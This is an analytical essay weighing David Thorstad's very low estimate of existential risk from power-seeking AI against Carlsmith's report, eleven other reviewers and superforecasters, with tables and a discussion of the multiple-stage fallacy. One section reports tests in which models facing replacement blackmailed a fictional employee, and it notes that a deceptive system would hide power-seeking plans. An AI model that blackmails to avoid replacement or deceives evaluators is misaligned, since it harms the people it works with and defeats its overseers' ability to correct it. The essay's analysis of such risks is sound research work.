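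The doubts in the 2026 paper also cannot be read as answers to the 2021 questionnaire, because the paper states Carlsmith's premises unconditionally and the questionnaire was for conditional probabilities. A reader could find an unconditional premise improbable simply because they doubt that anyone will build the AI systems it concerns.

Thorstad's total implies 99.99998% confidence that power-seeking AI will not cause an existential disaster by 2070. When Carlsmith announced his draft in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that even the confidence of about 95% implied by his 5% estimate seemed very high.

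### Evidence from language models

Thorstad's own evidence from AI systems is a conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving all living humans tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

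This shows that the model could recognise an obviously terrible plan. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would act, because Thorstad asked a leading question and the model had nothing to gain by answering badly. As he notes elsewhere in the paper, a system seeking to disempower humanity would not announce its plans. A deceptive system could therefore have given the same answer as a safe one.

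Tests that give a model something to do are more informative. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments that placed its own Claude models and other companies' models in fictional workplaces. In some experiments, a model learned that it was about to be replaced and had information it could use to blackmail an employee. Models from several companies often blackmailed the employee. A post in *rohinmshah's shortform*, an online discussion thread, compares such tests to tricking job applicants into thinking they have been hired and must blackmail a colleague to avoid being fired.

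These results bear directly on Alignment difficulty. Models that can explain why blackmail is wrong sometimes do it anyway, so moral understanding alone does not make a system safe. In Thorstad's terms, the behaviour resembles robbing a bank, because the model seriously harms someone to get something useful. That makes the 0.1% estimate very hard to defend, although the tests do not show that Alignment difficulty is true. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few acceptable ways to achieve their goals, and bad behaviour in a test does not show how much harder a safe system would be to build than an unsafe one. If developers can find this behaviour in tests and reliably train it away, Thorstad could still be right.

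The experiments provide very little evidence about Disempowerment. Blackmailing one fictional employee to avoid replacement is far from seeking permanent control over humanity, and the tests did not measure whether AI systems could gain such control or whether people could take it back. Someone could accept all the results, raise Thorstad's figure for Alignment difficulty a hundredfold, and leave his 0.5% for Disempowerment unchanged.

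## How other reviewers and superforecasters answered the same questions

Thorstad gave by far the lowest overall estimate of the twelve reviewers. The other eleven estimates range from under 0.001% to over 77%, and eight are between 0.4% and 30%.

| Reviewer | Overall | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
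| Nate Soares | over 77% | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| David Wallace | 2% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given |
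| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Anonymous 2 | under 0.001% | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% |

Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, mostly uses a shorter, three-stage version of the argument. He gives the stages probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He picked the six figures in the table quickly, as a check, and they multiply to 69%.

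Thorstad's answers on Timelines, High-impact failures and Catastrophe are within the range of the others. His answer on Alignment difficulty is the lowest, and the next lowest, Garfinkel's 15%, is 150 times as high. Leaving aside Anonymous 2, the next lowest figure for Disempowerment is Aschenbrenner's 20%, which is 40 times Thorstad's. If Thorstad had used Garfinkel's 15% and Aschenbrenner's 20% and kept his other four answers, his total would have been 0.13%, about 6,000 times as high.

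### Reasons for the low estimates

Garfinkel's doubts are the closest to Thorstad's. Garfinkel accepts that for most possible goals, the best plan would involve harmful grabs for power, but he doubts that training would produce systems that carry out such plans. Suppose developers penalise a robot for every hint of violence and for using the only door in its training building marked "FIRE EXIT". In a new building, the robot might walk through other fire exits but still not hurt anyone, in which case its objectives would be faulty but it would not seek power.

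Garfinkel also imagines a toy car that can leave its engine off or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Turning the engine on helps with almost any goal about where the car should go. But if people give negative feedback whenever the car does so, it will soon learn to leave the engine off, and adding a thousand more speeds would not make this harder to teach. Like Thorstad, he thinks that counting possible goals is little help in predicting what a trained system will do.

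Some failures are also much less natural than others. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers produces trousers that explode. Garfinkel thought it was an open question where an AI that kills everyone falls on this spectrum. Carlsmith liked the example. He worried mainly that a system might behave well during training because it planned to seek power later. Positive feedback would then strengthen the bad motive along with the good behaviour.

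Garfinkel gave Alignment difficulty only 15% because of these objections. Thorstad has similar doubts about instrumental convergence, so they do not explain why his estimate is 150 times lower than Garfinkel's.

Aschenbrenner reached almost the same total as Garfinkel, but for different reasons. He accepted Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. He expected people to fight hard against an AI with terrible objectives, and probably to win. He therefore thought that an AI that did take over would most likely have faults too slight to alarm anybody, such as maximising GDP and neglecting opera. He also thought an AI might end up with better values than people have, and he put Catastrophe at 50%. Carlsmith replied that in most futures where humanity loses power, people would have wanted to prevent it but been unable to.

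Anonymous 2's estimate is hard to interpret. The reviewer gave Catastrophe a probability far below 0.1%, even though that question is conditional on humanity permanently losing power, and nobody else answered below 50%. Carlsmith marks the answer in his summary as a possible misreading. Replacing it with Carlsmith's own 95% would raise the product roughly a thousandfold. The reviewer's written comments are mostly about how people might misuse AI and how the resulting accidents might lead to better safeguards. They offer little support for a total as low as Thorstad's.

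Wallace and Anonymous 1 both gave 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted anyone would build APS systems by 2070. Anonymous 1 was 90% sure it would be possible, but thought feedback from smaller problems would probably prevent a trillion-dollar disaster.

Recent AI progress therefore changes these estimates by very different amounts. If Timelines is certain and the other answers stay the same, Wallace's total rises from 2% to about 17%, Aschenbrenner's to 2.1% and Garfinkel's to 1.4%, while Thorstad's rises by only a third. But the other answers might change too. Aschenbrenner was optimistic partly because he expected people to gain years of experience with simpler AI before APS systems arrived, and faster progress leaves less time for that.

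### Reasons for the high estimates

Soares thought things would go wrong if alignment took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment, even if it was not extraordinarily difficult. He expected competition to push developers into using systems with obvious faults. He compared the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that new code will have no bugs.

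He also expected few useful warnings. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, so there might be no smaller disaster to learn from. If there was one, he expected society not to learn from it. He considered Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found this comparison fairly compelling, but he pointed to the public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, and thought that an AI that killed 50 million people could well lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

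Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, thought there was an even chance of APS systems by 2030. He too doubted that suitable warnings would come or that people would respond well to them. He gave Disempowerment a probability of 95%, while Thorstad gave it 0.5%, even though both estimates assume that a trillion-dollar disaster has already happened. Kokotajlo thought a disaster on that scale would mean people were already losing control. Thorstad's figure makes sense only if such disasters are nearly always recoverable.

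Carlsmith told Soares that he was considering raising his own Disempowerment estimate, because scenarios with a trillion-dollar AI disaster and scenarios where humanity loses all power might overlap more than he had assumed.

### What one outlier does to an average

The average of the twelve overall estimates varies greatly with the method used. The figures below treat "over 77%" as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.

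| Average | All twelve reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 18% |
| Median | 2.75% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The arithmetic mean of the reviewers' estimates is the probability you would assign if you thought each reviewer equally likely to be right. Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates account for 70% of it. Thorstad's estimate lowers the mean by about a twelfth, and an estimate of 0.1% would have lowered it by almost as much, because both numbers are close to zero on this scale.

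The geometric mean is the twelfth root of the product of the twelve estimates. It responds to the ratios between them, so Thorstad's answer alone cuts the result by more than half. If he had said 0.1%, the geometric mean would have been about 2%. A geometric mean of these reviews therefore depends heavily on how many zeros Thorstad wrote, which is probably the least reliable part of his estimate.

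### The superforecasters

In a separate project, the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, some of whom it classed as AI experts. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first worked alone, filling in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the 21 could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add forecasts. It reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

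| Stage | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Overall | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three stages and much more optimistic about the last three. They give Thorstad some support on Disempowerment, where their 5% is far closer in percentage points to his 0.5% than to Carlsmith's 40%. But their figure for Alignment difficulty is 580 times his, and their overall estimate is 50,000 times his.

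The six medians multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% that the superforecasters gave as their overall estimate. This need not be a mistake, because a group's averages do not have to multiply in the way that one person's probabilities do. Suppose one forecaster gives two stages 10% each and another gives them 90% each. Their products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. But the average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes a computer model built on the reviewers' answers, states the general rule:

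E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean across forecasters, and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when people who give a high figure for one stage tend to give a high one for the other. In the example, the covariance is 16 percentage points. The rule applies to means, but medians can be misleading in a similar way. When the model's builders added more and more uncertainty to Carlsmith's six figures, the median of the product fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed.

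Another possible explanation is that people give lower answers when they work through a list of stages. Good Judgment added a question about this, asking the superforecasters whether the product of their six figures differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and if so in which direction.

Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that the results had changed his views somewhat, but not by much. He found most of the written arguments unpersuasive, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also considered Catastrophe largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

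His caution about long-range questions is reasonable, because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2070. There is also some evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI. In a separate forecasting tournament on existential risk, their median prediction for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 alone seems to have cost about $60 million. One participant in that tournament said that their group barely argued. The twelve earlier reviewers were not a random sample, which is a different weakness.

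The format of a question can affect estimates as much as the choice of respondents. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a finding that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. People who think in percentages may stick to numbers between 1 and 99. It is unclear whether experts do the same, but the gap between the two formats is larger than the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates.

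### The objection to multiplying stages

Soares and Kokotajlo both thought that Carlsmith's method produces estimates that are too low. Critics call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability to seem reasonable, and ends up with a tiny product. If every step gets 50%, the product is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and suspected that it depended heavily on the number of steps.

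Several reviewers' figures are consistent with this suspicion. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because of this problem. Garfinkel later said he was surprised to get only 0.4% and would have guessed a couple of percent. He had found it hard to separate High-impact failures from Disempowerment and would rather have estimated Disempowerment directly. Carlsmith admitted to him that the six stages leave out one route to disempowerment, in which AI systems outgrow human institutions without first doing a trillion dollars of damage.

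Lifland, who estimated the risk at 30%, objected that Carlsmith's stages encourage people to imagine one system or group of systems causing a catastrophe, which makes it easy to forget how many developers would have to be careful. He wanted forecasters to ask instead how humanity could reach a position where no developer anywhere would deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith agreed that such a position matters, but thought a broader search for good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI.

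Soares made a similar point by multiplying the probabilities of conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if some of these conditions were not met. He thought an argument should have as many steps as the event requires, and that some events do require many, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterward, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In his view, any story of an AI catastrophe needed at least three steps: someone builds the AI, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time.

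The argument continued in 2025, when a critic on an online forum complained that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower claim, and the critic accepted the correction. The commenter still agreed that Carlsmith's report suffered from the fallacy, because AI could take over even without such incentives.

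Carlsmith has the stronger argument on whether to use stages, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. But the objection is a good warning about how people choose the probabilities, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea that the method had lowered some answers.

### How the objection applies to Thorstad

Carlsmith's summary does not list Thorstad among the reviewers who raised this objection, which would have counted against his own estimate. However, the usual form of the fallacy cannot explain that estimate. A reviewer who gave 50% at every stage would have reached 1.6%, about 70,000 times Thorstad's total, which is low because he gave two stages extremely low probabilities.

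A more relevant worry is that Thorstad did not let the earlier stages change his view of the later ones enough. Using Carlsmith's 40% for each of Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, and Thorstad's own figures elsewhere, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.7%. Thorstad's total must be at least 0.7% multiplied by the probability he gives to Carlsmith being right about both stages. Since his total is 0.000022%, that probability can be at most about 1 in 32,000.

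That would be remarkable confidence even if the two questions were unrelated, and they are closely related. If alignment is much harder than Thorstad expects, developers everywhere are likely to have the same trouble, so unsafe systems could come from many places at once. People would also have fewer trustworthy AI systems to defend themselves with, and would find it harder to repair faulty ones after an accident.

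Learning that alignment is hard would also be evidence that Carlsmith understands AI better than Thorstad does. Suppose Thorstad starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that Carlsmith is right about both stages. This alone contributes 0.04% to the probability of Alignment difficulty, two-fifths of the 0.1% Thorstad gives it. If alignment turns out to be difficult, the chance that Carlsmith is right rises from 0.1% to 40%. Disempowerment should then get at least 40% of 40%, or 16%, instead of 0.5%. Thorstad's total would be 32 times as high, at about 0.0007%.

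Taking the earlier stages into account does not always raise the estimate for a later one. It led Aschenbrenner to lower his figure for Catastrophe. Thorstad doubted that a loss of control would be permanent, and he could still doubt it if alignment proved difficult. The superforecasters gave Disempowerment only 5% on the same assumptions, so a low figure there is not unreasonable. But to defend 0.5% for Disempowerment alongside 0.1% for Alignment difficulty, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that people could regain control even if he had been badly wrong about how AI systems behave.
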